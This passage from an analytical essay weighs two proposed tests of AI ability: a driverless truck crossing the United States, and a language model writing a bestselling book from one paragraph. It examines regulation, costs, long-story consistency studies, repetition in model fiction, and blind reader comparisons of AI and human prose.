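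The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration's proposal on how freight companies may operate automated trucks had a target date of August but was still among the expected rules in late October, according to Land Line's *Flurry of rules from FMCSA headed your way?* (2026). Land Line's *DOT clearing path for driverless vehicles* describes a separate October proposal to remove the requirement for manual turn-signal controls in vehicles that only a machine can drive. Neither proposal would open California to driverless trucks.

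Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) reports that in July the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, asked Congress for a voluntary pilot programme that could override state laws. If Congress created one and included heavy trucks, a company might be able to send a self-driving truck across the country before it had satisfied California's rules.

### The rest of a trucker's work

A heavy truck burns roughly a gallon of diesel every seven miles, so it needs about 400 gallons for 2,800 miles, more than its tanks usually hold. The software has to find a truck stop, choose a free lane and park beside the pump. An attendant could then fill the tanks, but the truck would need a way to arrange and pay for the service.

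After a blowout, the truck can call a repair service, as many human truckers do. Sensors can detect the loss of pressure, but the software must also determine whether the truck can reach the next exit or has to stop at once.

Routine inspections are easier to arrange in advance. Guthrie (2026), in *PrePass, Kodiak AI collaborate to advance safe, scalable driverless trucking nationwide*, reports a partnership between Kodiak and PrePass, a company that helps trucks bypass weigh stations. Under its "enhanced inspections", a trained inspector checks the truck thoroughly before it leaves so that officers along the route have less reason to stop it. This is sensible for a freight service, but it spares the truck some of the conversations with officials that a human driver would have to manage.

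The requirement to put out warning triangles is no longer an obstacle to a driverless crossing. A federal exemption, which covers Aurora and other companies, lets driverless trucks use flashing beacons instead until October 2031. Regulators had refused Aurora's request in 2024. Land Line reports that a van driver sued over earlier waivers, arguing that the beacons put him at greater risk, but that an appeals court declined on 5 October to suspend the waivers while it considered the case.

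The Plus truck drove on snowy roads in 2019, but a person was ready to take over, so the trip does not show that it could have coped alone. On a long descent, a driver has to keep the speed low enough that the brakes don't overheat. Some mountain roads require tyre chains in bad weather, and somebody has to fit them. Interstate 10 avoids the highest passes, but heavy rain and hurricanes can close its eastern part. A machine could wait for the storm to pass, as a sensible driver would, because the truck test sets no time limit that would prevent it.

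City streets and loading docks are harder to avoid on the strict reading, since an outsider could choose a warehouse in Brooklyn as the starting point. Reversing into a dock is difficult because the trailer at first swings the opposite way from the cab. Embark planned to leave this work to local drivers, who would exchange trailers with the driverless trucks at depots beside the highway. The company therefore expected its future driverless trucks to pass only something like the lenient version of the test.

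Emergencies may be the hardest part. In July 2026 the federal road-safety regulator warned developers about "a clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other emergency workers. Mondaq lists vehicles that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances, or failed to respond properly to flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. The warning covered driverless vehicles in general, so it is weak evidence of how often trucks make these mistakes. But a human trucker who has never seen a burning bus still knows to keep away from it and leave room for the fire engine, and software trained only on ordinary traffic may fail to do either.

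### How long the journey would take

At the average speed of about 67 miles an hour on Aurora's Phoenix route, a 2,800-mile crossing takes

2,800 ÷ 67 ≈ 41.8 hours

of driving. A lone driver, limited to 11 hours at the wheel between rests, would need three full shifts and another 8.8 hours of driving, with three 10-hour rests in between:

41.8 + (3 × 10) ≈ 71.8 hours

The half-hour break in each of the four shifts brings the total to about 74 hours. The driverless truck would save about 32 hours, or 43%, not counting fuel stops.

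Real journeys are slower. Kodiak's 2022 loop took 114 hours, an average of 49 miles an hour including stops. At that pace, 2,800 miles would take 57 hours. Rodrigues estimated in 2018 that a driverless truck could cover 2,400 miles in two days, which seems realistic because it implies almost the same average.

Kodiak achieved its pace by changing safety drivers. Two human truckers who take turns driving can also keep a truck moving for most of the day and night, so the machine's large advantage is over a lone driver.

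### Which obstacles test intelligence

Cost and demand may delay a crossing even after the law permits one. Axios' *The math is improving for autonomous trucks* (2026) cites a Goldman estimate that an automated truck costs about $8.60 a mile, compared with $2.26 for a human-driven truck on Bot Auto's Texas route. At those rates, a 2,800-mile crossing would cost about $24,000 in an automated truck and $6,300 with a human driver. Goldman expects the automated cost to fall to as little as $2 a mile by 2035. A company seeking publicity could afford one expensive trip, but most of the industry has more reason to improve busy regional routes. Financial Express describes driverless operations as concentrated on defined routes and freight corridors. The lack of a crossing is therefore weak evidence that the software could not manage one.

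| Obstacle | Main kind | What overcoming it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency scenes, police directions and unfamiliar roadworks | Intelligence | The system can understand situations its engineers did not prepare it for, provided nobody advises it remotely |
| Deciding whether to continue in a storm or after a fault | Intelligence | It can weigh risks and revise a plan |
| Snow, steep descents, docks and city streets | Driving skill | It can generalise further within driving |
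| Fuel, tyres and chains | Mechanical | Somebody has supplied robot hands or paid a helper |
| California's permit and other state laws | Legal | Regulators have accepted the developer's evidence of safety |
| High costs and little demand for a single crossing | Commercial | Somebody has decided that the trip is worth the money |

A judge could test the first three rows without waiting for the others. Where the law requires it, a safety driver would sit at the wheel and act only to prevent danger. Staff would handle fuel and repairs. On the morning of departure, an outsider would choose a route with city streets at both ends, and would publish a log of every intervention and every piece of remote advice. The trip would fail the strict reading because a person supervised it. But if the log showed no interventions or remote advice, the trip would be better evidence of the system's driving ability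 than one with an empty cab on a route its developer had chosen and rehearsed.

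## Generating a whole book from one paragraph

Unlike driving a truck in California, writing a book requires no permit, and a language model does it cheaply enough that researchers can produce hundreds. In *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, Wan and Chen (2026) had models write stories of up to about 100,000 words, each from a single prompt. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an inexpensive Chinese model, a story as long as a 200-page book cost about 64 cents. Another language model judged the stories, with no human readers, so the study is better evidence about length and consistency than about whether anyone would enjoy the books.

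### Fitting 200 pages into a model

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. English prose averages about four tokens for every three words, so a 200-page book of 50,000 to 60,000 words is roughly 67,000 to 80,000 tokens. By 2025 some commercial models could take into account about a million tokens at once (their context window), enough for a dozen such books. Limits on output are tighter, but GPT-5 could produce up to 128,000 tokens in one response, including those it used for reasoning. In principle, a model has therefore been able to write such a book in one run since 2025.

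Many models stop far short of the length requested. In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked a range of models for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words, less than a fifth of a short book. GPT-5 averaged 9,050 words, but Grok 4 averaged 2,765 and the older GPT-4o only 1,241. Wan and Chen asked for 10,000 words in one response and counted anything within 20% of that length as a success. DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded on 21% of first attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna on 74%. They capped each response at 32,768 tokens, including reasoning, so a model that reasons at length may have reached the cap before finishing.

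Developers can train models to write more at once, but good novel-length examples are scarce. Most instead have the model write one chapter at a time, but then chapter 20 has to be consistent with the previous 19.

### From premise to last chapter

Wan and Chen's system, NSTAgent, illustrates the usual method, using ordinary models without further training. The model first expands the user's prompt into a premise of about 300 words, covering the main conflict, protagonist, setting and ending. For longer books, it then writes a synopsis and divides the story into a few acts. It uses these to make an outline that gives each chapter a title, a description and a target length. A 50,000-word story gets about 25 chapters and a 100,000-word one about 40. The outline does not change after that.

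The model then writes the chapters in order. For each one it receives the original prompt, the whole outline and a set of notes, but none of the earlier chapters. The notes describe each character's current situation and list past events that may matter later and unresolved plot points, such as an unexplained clue. The model can also search the earlier text or reread up to three chapters. If its draft is too long or too short, the software sends it back. Once a draft is accepted, the model may correct a few inconsistencies, and it must update the notes before going on.

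Many earlier systems relied on a running summary, which the model rewrote after every chapter. Facts drift as the summary is rewritten. One of Wan and Chen's prompts was about a videotape that plants false memories in anyone born after 1990, so birth dates were essential to the plot. In the version written with a running summary, Dr Vale's birth year was 1961 in an early chapter, "approximately 1963" in the summary, and 1963 near the end. NSTAgent's version kept the year the same because its character notes repeated it. But notes can also preserve a mistake. In a horror story, NSTAgent called a bishop Armitage in the opening chapter and Haldane four chapters later. The new name went into the notes, and the story never used the original name again.

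NSTAgent does not revise the finished manuscript. Other systems put more effort into repair. *ConWriter* (2026), for example, checks and repairs the story as it writes. People who write with AI usually choose the premise, approve the outline, pick among drafts and fix the continuity themselves. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) notes that people can already build long works from short generated excerpts "with human steering and iterative prompting", and that companies such as Sudowrite help them do so.

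Typing new plot instructions for every chapter breaks the one-paragraph rule on any reading. NSTAgent made about 161 calls to DeepSeek-V4-Flash for a 50,000-word story, but it satisfies the lenient reading of the book test because the user supplied only the opening prompt and the model generated the outline. The strict reading allows no other human guidance on plot or style, and NSTAgent's built-in instructions specify scenes with "dialogue, sensory detail, and internal experience". It would be harsh to fail a book for such generic advice, but a template that required a betrayal halfway through would be a violation. In a doubtful case, a judge could have the developer remove the instruction and see whether the book gets worse.

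### What the long stories were like

*$300 for the best sci-fi prompt* describes an early attempt to get publishable fiction from a short prompt, a LessWrong contest for the best way to make GPT-4 write the first chapter of a science-fiction novel. The organisers generated three stories with each entry, using their own short plot summaries, and scored each story from 1 to 10 by how much they wanted to read on. The winning prompt had 59 words, and one of 1,100 words came a close second. The organisers thought GPT-4 wrote better than a novice with some years of practice, but far below the level of the Nebula awards. They noticed that it reused many phrases, and thought publication would require a competent editor. One commenter could not read past the first paragraph or two of any story.

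The winning scenes were only a few hundred words long, so contradictions had little chance to build up. By 2026 the stories were more than a hundred times as long, and researchers could measure consistency. The table shows how many contradictions Wan and Chen's judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reported per 10,000 words. In the longer stories, the judge mainly checked roughly the last 10,000 words against everything that came before.

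| Target length | GPT-5.6 Luna with notes | GPT-5.6 Luna with running summary | DeepSeek-V4-Flash with notes | DeepSeek-V4-Flash with running summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 words | 6.8 | 6.7 | 6.4 | 9.2 |
| 20,000 words | 7.7 | 9.0 | 8.4 | 10.9 |
| 50,000 words | 7.7 | 9.1 | 8.9 | 11.5 |
| 100,000 words | 7.2 | 9.4 | 7.2 | 11.8 |

With notes, the error rate barely rises as the stories get longer, so a story five times as long has about five times as many errors. A 50,000-word book by Luna would have nearly 40 reported contradictions. The real number is probably much lower. When Wan and Chen planted contradictions in stories to test the judge, it reported each one under about four headings on average, which suggests the book would have about ten distinct contradictions.

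Li and colleagues found far fewer errors, only 0.11 per 10,000 words in GPT-5's stories, using a checker based on another OpenAI model, o4-mini. That checker caught 55% of planted errors, and 88% of the errors it reported were real. If we adjust for both figures and assume that the rate holds at greater length, a 50,000-word book would have about one error. The two studies used the same kind of prompts and overlapping methods, yet on the most comparable measure, Wan and Chen's rate for Luna when it writes a story in a single response is nearly 50 times Li and colleagues' rate for GPT-5. A newer model is unlikely to make 50 times as many errors, so most of the difference must come from the checkers. Comparisons within either study are therefore more useful than the absolute counts.

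Li and colleagues found that errors increased roughly in line with a story's length, and that mistakes about facts and timelines were the most common. Contradictions about geography came, on average, 31% of a story's length after the original fact. In a 200-page book that would be about 60 pages, by which time many readers will have forgotten the original fact. Models also made more errors when they invented a story from a minimal setup than when they continued or expanded existing material, which makes a test that limits the prompt to a paragraph harder.

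The plots were more coherent than might be expected. The judge counted about one abandoned plot thread in each of Luna's 10,000-word stories and about two in each of its 100,000-word stories.

### How errors add up over 40 chapters

Most contradictions are as trivial as a change of eye colour, but some ruin the plot, such as a murderer who turns out to have been abroad at the time. Suppose each of a book's 40 chapters has a 2% chance of containing a plot-breaking contradiction, independently of the others. The chance that the whole book has none is

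0.98^40 ≈ 45%

The 2% is an assumption. Luna's 100,000-word stories had about 1.7 reported contradictions per chapter, or about 0.4 after allowing for some being counted more than once. At the lower rate, 2% means roughly one contradiction in 20 breaks the plot, which seems plausible.

If a checker finds a proportion d of these errors and the model repairs every one it finds, the chance of a clean book becomes

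(1 − 0.02 × (1 − d))^40

With the 55% detection rate of Li and colleagues' checker, this comes to about 70%. A second check helps only if it finds errors the first one missed, and the same model reading the same text will probably miss many of the same things.

Revision can also do harm. Wan and Chen planted pairs of consistent statements, and their judge flagged 25% of them as contradictions of the type it was looking for. If a checker raises a false alarm in 25% of sound chapters, and one rewrite in ten introduces a new plot-breaking error, the needless rewrites would do more damage than the useful ones prevent.

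| Checking and revision | Chance of a plot-breaking error per chapter | Clean books |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 45% |
| One check that finds 17% of errors | 1.7% | 51% |
| One check that finds 55% | 0.9% | 70% |
| Two independent checks that each find 55% | 0.4% | 85% |
| One check that finds 55%, with frequent false alarms and careless rewriting | 3.5% | 24% |

Real errors are not independent, because one slip in the notes affects every later chapter, as the bishop's change of name shows. For a given number of errors, this makes clean books more common, because the errors are concentrated in fewer books. If the same number of plot-breaking errors always came in pairs, about 67% of unchecked books would be clean.

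A developer could also generate several drafts and keep the best. Without any checking, at least one of three drafts would be clean 83% of the time, and three 100,000-word stories from DeepSeek-V4-Flash would cost about $4 in total. But finding the clean draft would still require a good checker or a patient reader.

### The same story again

A book can be consistent and still resemble every other book by the same model. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) asked four models for 20,000 stories, using five bare requests such as "Write a story". At least one of 11 words, including "lighthouse", "clockmaker" and the names Elias, Mara and Elara, appeared in 88.3% of the stories. About half of the stories had a lighthouse, and "Elias" was 900 times as frequent as in a collection of contemporary novels.

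The models did not pick up this habit from ordinary literature. Hamilton and Mimno searched the published training data of one of the models, OLMo 3. Only 3.8% of the stories used in the later stages of training, when developers teach a model to follow instructions and give answers people prefer, contained any of the 11 words. Hamilton and Mimno suspect that this training steers models away from adult content and copyrighted characters, leaving harmless characters such as lighthouse keepers.

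A paragraph that names the hero and sets the story in Lagos would remove the most obvious repetition, but models' stories also tend to have similar narratives. D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, compared stories by people and ten models, written from 44 specific prompts on a Reddit writing forum. Each comparison tested which of two candidate stories had a narrative more similar to that of a reference story. When the reference was a human story, an automatic method judged another human story more similar than a model's only 31% of the time. When the reference was a model's story, a second story by the same model was judged more similar over 80% of the time for most of the models. D K and Hatzel conclude that the strongest models converge on an average narrative, which is fairly close to many human stories, while the human stories are far from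 one another. The stories were only 200 to 300 words long, so books may have more room to diverge.

Simple remedies work badly. D K and Hatzel found that telling the model what to avoid, or making its word choices more random, did little for diversity. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, tried to fix names alone, across 44,782 stories from 20 models. Banning the favourite names made the models settle on new favourites, many of them not real names at all. A better method was to write the story with blanks for the names, have the model propose several sets of names with a probability for each, and then choose among the sets with weights proportional to

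p × e^(−λs)

Here p is the probability the model gave a set of names, s measures how often those names have already appeared, and λ controls how much repetition counts. This method and a stricter variant cut the chance that two randomly chosen characters share a name from 7.3% to as little as 0.4%. The method needs a countable unit such as a name, so it would be much harder to apply to a plot.

Wilkens (2026), in *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies*, found less sameness than the other studies. He had models write chapters as invented authors, each with a biography, and compared the results with human novels. The generated fiction was less homogeneous than the human fiction by his measure, and its vocabulary differed only weakly. Varying the instructions evidently reduces sameness. But he holds that nobody has yet shown that current systems can produce high-quality,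 book-length narratives that reliably follow a specified style or cultural setting.

Sameness may not stop a single book from selling, because a reader who has never read about Elias will not be tired of him. It matters more to a firm that publishes a thousand books. Similar books would tend to succeed or fail together, so the firm would have far fewer than a thousand independent chances at the bestseller list. Readers may also learn to recognize signs that a language model wrote a book. According to *The Ghost Couple* (2026), the name Elara Voss, apparently unknown before language models, appears in at least 62 books on Amazon.

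### Can a model judge a novel?

Almost all the scores for long fiction come from language models, because reading hundreds of novels is slow and expensive. Wan and Chen's judge wrote five criteria for each prompt and scored the stories from 1 to 10. Luna's stories with notes averaged between 9.2 and 9.3 at every length. But a 10,000-word story that DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote in one response, without a planning system, averaged 8.7. A very small model scored 4.8 with the full system. The scores can therefore distinguish a weak model from a strong one, but they leave little room to distinguish a competent story from one that thousands of people would buy. Some criteria also reward following instructions more than storytelling. For a prompt that asked for dialogue only, one criterion was that the story contain no narration or speaker tags.

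Yang and Jin (2025), in *What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories?*, compare models' judgments with readers' more directly. They collected 600 newly published books, averaging 121,000 tokens, along with readers' ratings and reviews, and tried three ways of having a model judge a whole book: scoring the parts and combining the results, revising one running assessment while reading, and scoring a summary. The running assessment did worst. Scoring the parts was better for details, and scoring a summary was cheaper. Their own model, NovelCritique, agreed with readers better than GPT-4o did, though beating GPT-4o is a modest achievement by 2026 standards. Agreement on published books may also not carry over to machine-written ones, which can be fluent throughout and still dull.

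Automatic judges agree with people reasonably well on narrower questions. D K and Hatzel's best method agreed with human annotators 82% of the time about which of two very short stories was more similar to a third, while the annotators agreed with one another 86% of the time. The task did not involve judging which story was better.

Length makes judging harder. When an earlier version of Wan and Chen's judging method covered whole stories, the judge reported 3.7 contradictions at 20,000 words and only 9.3 at 100,000. It was evidently missing many, which would make long books look more consistent than short ones. Restricting the search to the final chapters largely solved this for obvious errors. The judge then identified 119 of 120 planted contradictions by type, even when the two statements were 100,000 words apart. It is unknown how many subtle contradictions it missed.

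People are an imperfect standard too. Li and colleagues paid two professional web novelists to look for planted errors in 200 stories, and they found only 17%, while the checker found 55%. But the novelists were paid $1 a story and did the work in two days, so the result probably reflects haste as much as ability. If professionals who are looking for contradictions miss most of them, ordinary readers will miss even more, and minor inconsistencies are unlikely to keep a book off the bestseller list. A book is more likely to fail because it bores readers, which none of these consistency checks measures.

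Developers can also train a model to score higher with the judge. Wan and Chen rewarded the very small model for chapters that other models rated well. Reported contradictions fell by about a fifth and the quality score rose from 4.8 to 5.2, though they tested it on only 20 prompts. The stories may have improved, but as developers train on such scores, the scores become weaker evidence of what a human reader would think. A better test would be to give people complete machine-written novels and record how many they finish.

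## Blind comparisons of AI and human prose

Most blind comparisons of human and machine writing use passages of no more than a page or two. In *The AI-Fiction Paradox*, Elkins (2026) announces a study of complete AI-generated novels and counts it among the first of its kind. The most detailed evidence of how readers respond to excerpts of machine prose comes from *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, a 2025 experiment by Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon.

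### Imitating famous authors

The researchers recruited 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes, such as the Iowa Writers' Workshop. Nearly all had a Master of Fine Arts degree (MFA) or were studying for one. The writers had to imitate one of 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang, Margaret Atwood and Stephen King, in no more than 450 words. Each writer received 20 samples of the author's work, a description of the style, and a detailed summary of one real passage, from which they wrote their own version. They had no deadline and earned $75 for each excerpt.

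The researchers gave the same instructions to three language models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro). In a second condition, they fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on the complete works of each of 30 living authors.

The judges were the 28 writers, who never saw their own excerpts, and 516 college-educated general readers from the US and UK. They saw a human and an AI excerpt side by side, without labels, and chose the better-written one. In separate trials they also saw the author's original passage and chose the closer imitation.

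| Judges and question | Prompted AI: odds ratio | Prompted AI: share choosing it | Fine-tuned AI: odds ratio | Fine-tuned AI: share choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFA writers, style | 0.16 | 29% | 8.16 | 74% |
| MFA writers, quality | 0.13 | 27% | 1.87 | 58% |
| General readers, style | 1.06 | 51% | 16.65 | 80% |
| General readers, quality | 1.82 | 57% | 5.42 | 70% |

The odds ratios look more dramatic than the shares. If readers choose the AI excerpt with probability p, the odds of choosing it are p ÷ (1 − p), and the odds of choosing the human one are (1 − p) ÷ p. Dividing the first by the second gives

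odds ratio = (p ÷ (1 − p))²

so an odds ratio of 8.16 means that the AI won about 74% of the time, not 89%. The study gives the shares for the fine-tuned models, and this formula supplies those for the prompted ones.

Experts clearly preferred the human writing to the prompted AI's, but after fine-tuning they narrowly preferred the AI's for quality, at 58% (95% confidence interval about 52% to 63%). General readers preferred the AI's writing even before fine-tuning, although they hardly agreed with one another about which excerpts were better. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, their agreement on quality in the prompted condition was 0.08, compared with 0.41 for the experts.

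*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports on the same 28 experts and a panel of 131 lay judges. Its margins are larger. Experts preferred the human text in 82.7% of cases before fine-tuning and the AI text in 62% afterwards. These figures may be majority verdicts, since three experts judged each pair. If each expert independently chose the human text 73.5% of the time, the majority would choose it about 83% of the time.

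The judges also had to explain their choices. Lay judges mostly mentioned flow, clarity and whether a passage was easy to follow. Experts wrote about narrative voice, characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax. In later interviews with 21 of the writers, many said they could no longer confidently tell good AI writing from human writing.

The published experiment always compared AI imitations of an author with imitations by human writers. Lit Hub's *When AI Tries to Sound Like Us* instead describes graduate students preferring AI imitations of writers such as Junot Díaz to the writers themselves. The human imitators were talented young writers, who may not do their best work in somebody else's voice. They had read 20 excerpts for the task, while the fine-tuned model had trained on everything the author had published. The experiment also included only one excerpt from each fine-tuned model,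 so its thousands of judgments concern 30 pieces of fine-tuned AI writing.

### What fine-tuning changed and what it cost

To make training examples, the researchers bought the authors' e-books, cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words, and had GPT-4o describe what happened in each. They then trained the model to produce the author's words from the description. They left the test passages out of the training data and checked that the new excerpts did not copy their sources.

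In an interview for the University of Michigan's *When AI learns an author's voice, even experts prefer it* (2026), Dhillon says that experts disliked the prompted models' over-explained emotions, stock metaphors and smoothness that felt unearned. He says a prompted model must infer a voice from a few samples and falls back on generic "literary" habits, while a fine-tuned one has learned the author's rhythms and word choices.

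The detection results fit this account. Pangram, a program that estimates whether a machine wrote a text, identified 97% of the prompted excerpts as machine-written but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Experts were less likely to choose prompted excerpts that Pangram rated as more machine-like, and fine-tuning largely removed this pattern. But the density of clichés explained only about 16% of the original pattern, and three measured features of style together explained about a quarter, so most of what the experts disliked remains unidentified.

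Dhillon gives two explanations for the model's difficulty with Tony Tulathimutte: he has written fewer books, and his transgressive humour and internet slang are hard to copy without making them bland. The first is less convincing than the second, because more training text did not produce better imitations across the 30 authors.

Besides fine-tuning, the two conditions also differed in their models and authors. The prompted results pool three models and 50 authors, while the fine-tuned results come from GPT-4o and 30 authors. When the researchers compared the conditions author by author, the AI's share still rose by a median of 34 percentage points for style and 13 for quality. Dropping the dead authors therefore doesn't fully explain the improvement, though the change of models could account for some of the smaller gain in quality.

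Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words of raw text cost between $25 and $276 per author, with a median of $81. The MFA writers would have charged about $25,000 for a manuscript of that length. This comparison leaves out the human work of turning raw text into a publishable book, which could easily cost more than the fine-tuning and generation. Generation accounts for only $3 of the total, so a developer who already has a fine-tuned model can produce another draft for about that much.

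Detection has improved since the experiment. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) finds that leading general-purpose models, given a simple prompt, identify AI prose about as well as a newer version of Pangram. This doesn't show that they would identify prose from a model fine-tuned on a single author, which the older detectors missed.

### The New York Times quiz

GPT-4o was several model generations old by 2026. A more recent but less carefully controlled comparison comes from a quiz that Kevin Roose and Stuart A. Thompson published in the New York Times in March 2026. In each of five pairs, readers chose between a short passage by a well-known writer and one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* reports a result of 54% for the AI among more than 86,000 readers and cites this as independent support for its findings.

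The support is weaker than it looks. *[Hot take] Problems with AI prose*, a LessWrong post, lists the split for each pair.

| Category | Human source | Chose human | Chose AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary fiction | Cormac McCarthy, *Blood Meridian* | 50% | 50% |
| Fantasy | Ursula K. Le Guin, *A Wizard of Earthsea* | 51% | 49% |
| Science writing | Carl Sagan, *The Demon-Haunted World* | 35% | 65% |
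| Historical fiction | Hilary Mantel, *Wolf Hall* | 56% | 44% |
| Poetry | Elizabeth Bishop, "The Fish" | 52% | 48% |

The AI's average share is about 51%, but it falls to about 48% without the Sagan pair, which isn't fiction. The AI's overall lead therefore depends on that one pair. The headline figure of 54% may count the readers who chose the AI in most of their five pairs.

Adding readers cannot fix this. With 86,000 votes on a pair, the margin of error for that pair is about a third of a percentage point, so we know very precisely what Times readers thought of these ten passages. To draw a conclusion about AI and human prose in general, we have to treat the pairs as the sample, and there are only five. Their AI shares have a standard deviation of about 8 points, which gives a standard error of

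8.0 ÷ √5 ≈ 3.6 points

and, with so few pairs, a 95% confidence interval of roughly 41% to 61%. Another 86,000 readers would leave that interval almost unchanged, while another 50 pairs would shrink it considerably.

Even this interval assumes that the pairs were picked at random. *AI or Humans?* (2026), a blog post, quotes the newspaper's explanation that it asked the AI to choose "an existing piece of strong writing" and then write its own version. A model that chooses the human passage might favour ones it can match. Fame could also help the human side. The post points out that readers of modern American poetry would probably recognise one of the passages at once. All the passages are under 80 words. FlowingData (2026) notes that such short passages don't need sustained coherence and expects longer ones to favour human writers for now.

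The quiz improves on the imitation experiment in one respect, because it compared Claude with the famous writers themselves. Rough parity with McCarthy and Le Guin among general readers is impressive, even over a few sentences. The LessWrong poster, who preferred the human passage every time, thinks Claude's metaphors fail on inspection. In Claude's answer to Le Guin, for example, a fever that a healer brings down "will rise again somewhere", which the poster says doesn't show a remedy having a cost. Readers may never inspect the metaphor that closely, whether they are taking a five-minute quiz or reading a thriller on a beach.

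### What a preference measures

Readers in a blind test may choose partly by guessing who wrote each text. Read Max's *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?*, an essay in a newsletter on technology and culture, cites a 2024 experiment by Brian Porter and Edouard Machery in which people tried to distinguish AI poems from human ones. They were right 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than chance, which suggests they noticed a difference but misread it. They seem to have mistaken the difficulty of the human poems for machine incoherence. If people want to prefer human writing but wrongly think the smoother text is human, they will choose the AI text.

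Lay judges in Chakrabarty and Dhillon's study said they liked prose that was easy to follow, which counts somewhat against this theory. People don't always know why they prefer something, but a liking for clarity is enough to explain their choices. The essay's other argument seems stronger. Developers train chatbots partly by showing people two answers and rewarding the model for the kind they prefer, so a side-by-side comparison of short texts is close to the task the models are trained for most.

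Porter and Machery used whole poems, and other researchers have used whole stories. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) brings together five sets of AI and human stories to explain why earlier studies disagree. In one, critics ranked stories by the novelist Patricio Pron above those of GPT-4, while other studies found that lay readers often preferred AI texts. The paper's explanation is that a group of readers favours AI texts when their features match its tastes. This is consistent with the imitation experiment, where general readers judged the AI's writing more favourably than experts did in both conditions. General readers matter more for the book test because they are closer to the people who buy popular books.

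### Telling readers that a machine wrote it

Blind tests hide the author's name, which buyers normally see. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) describes an experiment that paired stylistic exercises by the French writer Raymond Queneau with GPT-4's versions. Some participants saw the pairs without labels, some with the correct labels, and some with the labels swapped. Comparing the last two groups isolates the effect of the label, since the texts are identical. Read Max reports that people shown labels consistently favour whatever is labelled human, even when a machine wrote it, and that AI models acting as judges do so even more strongly.

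Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, found no such penalty. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write two cheerful stories of about 200 words, then told some readers that the author was Claude, others that it was "J. Taylor, an American short fiction writer", and a third group nothing. Averaged over four 1-to-7 ratings, the stories scored 4.52 with the AI label, 4.72 with the human label and 4.37 with no label. None of the differences was statistically significant.

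The study had only 254 readers after exclusions. The 95% confidence interval for the AI penalty, calculated from the published averages, runs from about −0.2 to +0.6 points, so the label may have had no effect or may have lowered ratings by more than half a point. Todasco and Cesare excluded 43 people who could not correctly recall the label. That makes sense for measuring its effect on people who notice it, but a real disclosure in small print would affect fewer readers.

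The label had a much larger effect on how much work readers thought had gone into the story. They typically estimated 148 minutes when it was credited to J. Taylor and 6 minutes when it was credited to Claude, and people who imagined more effort tended to enjoy the story more. An AI label could hurt a novel more than a 200-word story, because readers may admire the years a novelist spent on a book but don't expect a vignette to take long.

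Readers with a low opinion of AI were less willing to recommend the stories labelled as AI-written, while the label made no difference to enthusiasts. A book can become a bestseller without pleasing the average reader, so a divided public could still supply enough buyers. The strict reading of the book test rules out labelling the book as AI-written until it is on the bestseller list, but rumours can have the same effect as a label. *Frontier models need only one text* reports that the eventual winner of the 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize was accused of using AI before being cleared of misconduct.

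### From 450 words to a book

A test of excerpts leaves out much of what people pay for in a novel. Elkins argues that a good plot must surprise readers as it happens and seem inevitable afterwards. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Darcy's letter shocks Elizabeth, but Jane Austen has already planted clues about Wickham. An excerpt containing the letter could not show whether the author had prepared for it. Romance novels need the same skill because readers must still wonder how the couple will end up together, even though everybody knows they will.

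Imitating a particular author also gives the machine a voice to copy. Elkins and Jon Chun had already fine-tuned GPT-2 and GPT-3 on single authors, and reported in 2020 that the output captured even styles as distinctive as Faulkner's and Borges's. But they could not get the models to stay coherent at length. Voice may therefore be one of the easier parts of a novel to automate, and models could imitate it well years before they can write a whole book successfully.

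Defenders of short tests can reply that readers also judge popular fiction page by page. A shopper may read the opening before buying, and a reader bored by page ten may never reach the twist. Chakrabarty and his colleagues argue that an excerpt isolates the voice and quality a writer has to sustain throughout a longer work, and that human novelists also build their books from smaller pieces. This is a good reason to treat strong excerpts as nearly a requirement for a popular book, but they aren't sufficient, because someone who enjoys every page but finds the ending pointless is unlikely to recommend the book.

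In the imitation experiment, the people and the models also had little to invent, because both worked from a detailed account of what happened in a real author's passage. At 450 words an excerpt, a 50,000-word book would need more than 110 such accounts, but the book test allows one paragraph for the whole book. Under the strict reading, fine-tuning on a chosen author would also count as forbidden guidance on style. Dhillon expects models to imitate an author's voice in longer work before they can write a strong novel without human guidance.

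Winning most comparisons is also different from producing an exceptional book. Suppose, for illustration, that the quality of human manuscripts follows a bell curve and that only the best one in a thousand could become a bestseller. Let d be the machine's average lead and s the spread of its manuscripts, both measured in standard deviations of human quality. The machine wins 58% of random comparisons, as it did among the experts, if

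Φ(d ÷ √(1 + s²)) = 0.58

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If machine manuscripts vary as much as human ones (s = 1), d is about 0.29, and about 2.5 in a thousand reach the bestseller standard. If they vary 30% less (s = 0.7), d is about 0.25, and only about one in 40,000 does. The same 58% is thus compatible with a machine that writes potential bestsellers more often than people do and with one that almost never writes them. Stories by one model tend to have similar plots, so their quality may also vary less, but 30 excerpts are far too few to measure how often a machine writes something outstanding.

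The judges in the imitation experiment also had to choose one excerpt from each pair, even if they disliked both. All were paid, with general readers earning about $15 an hour. A bestseller, by contrast, needs people who have never heard of the author to buy the book and spend several evenings reading it.

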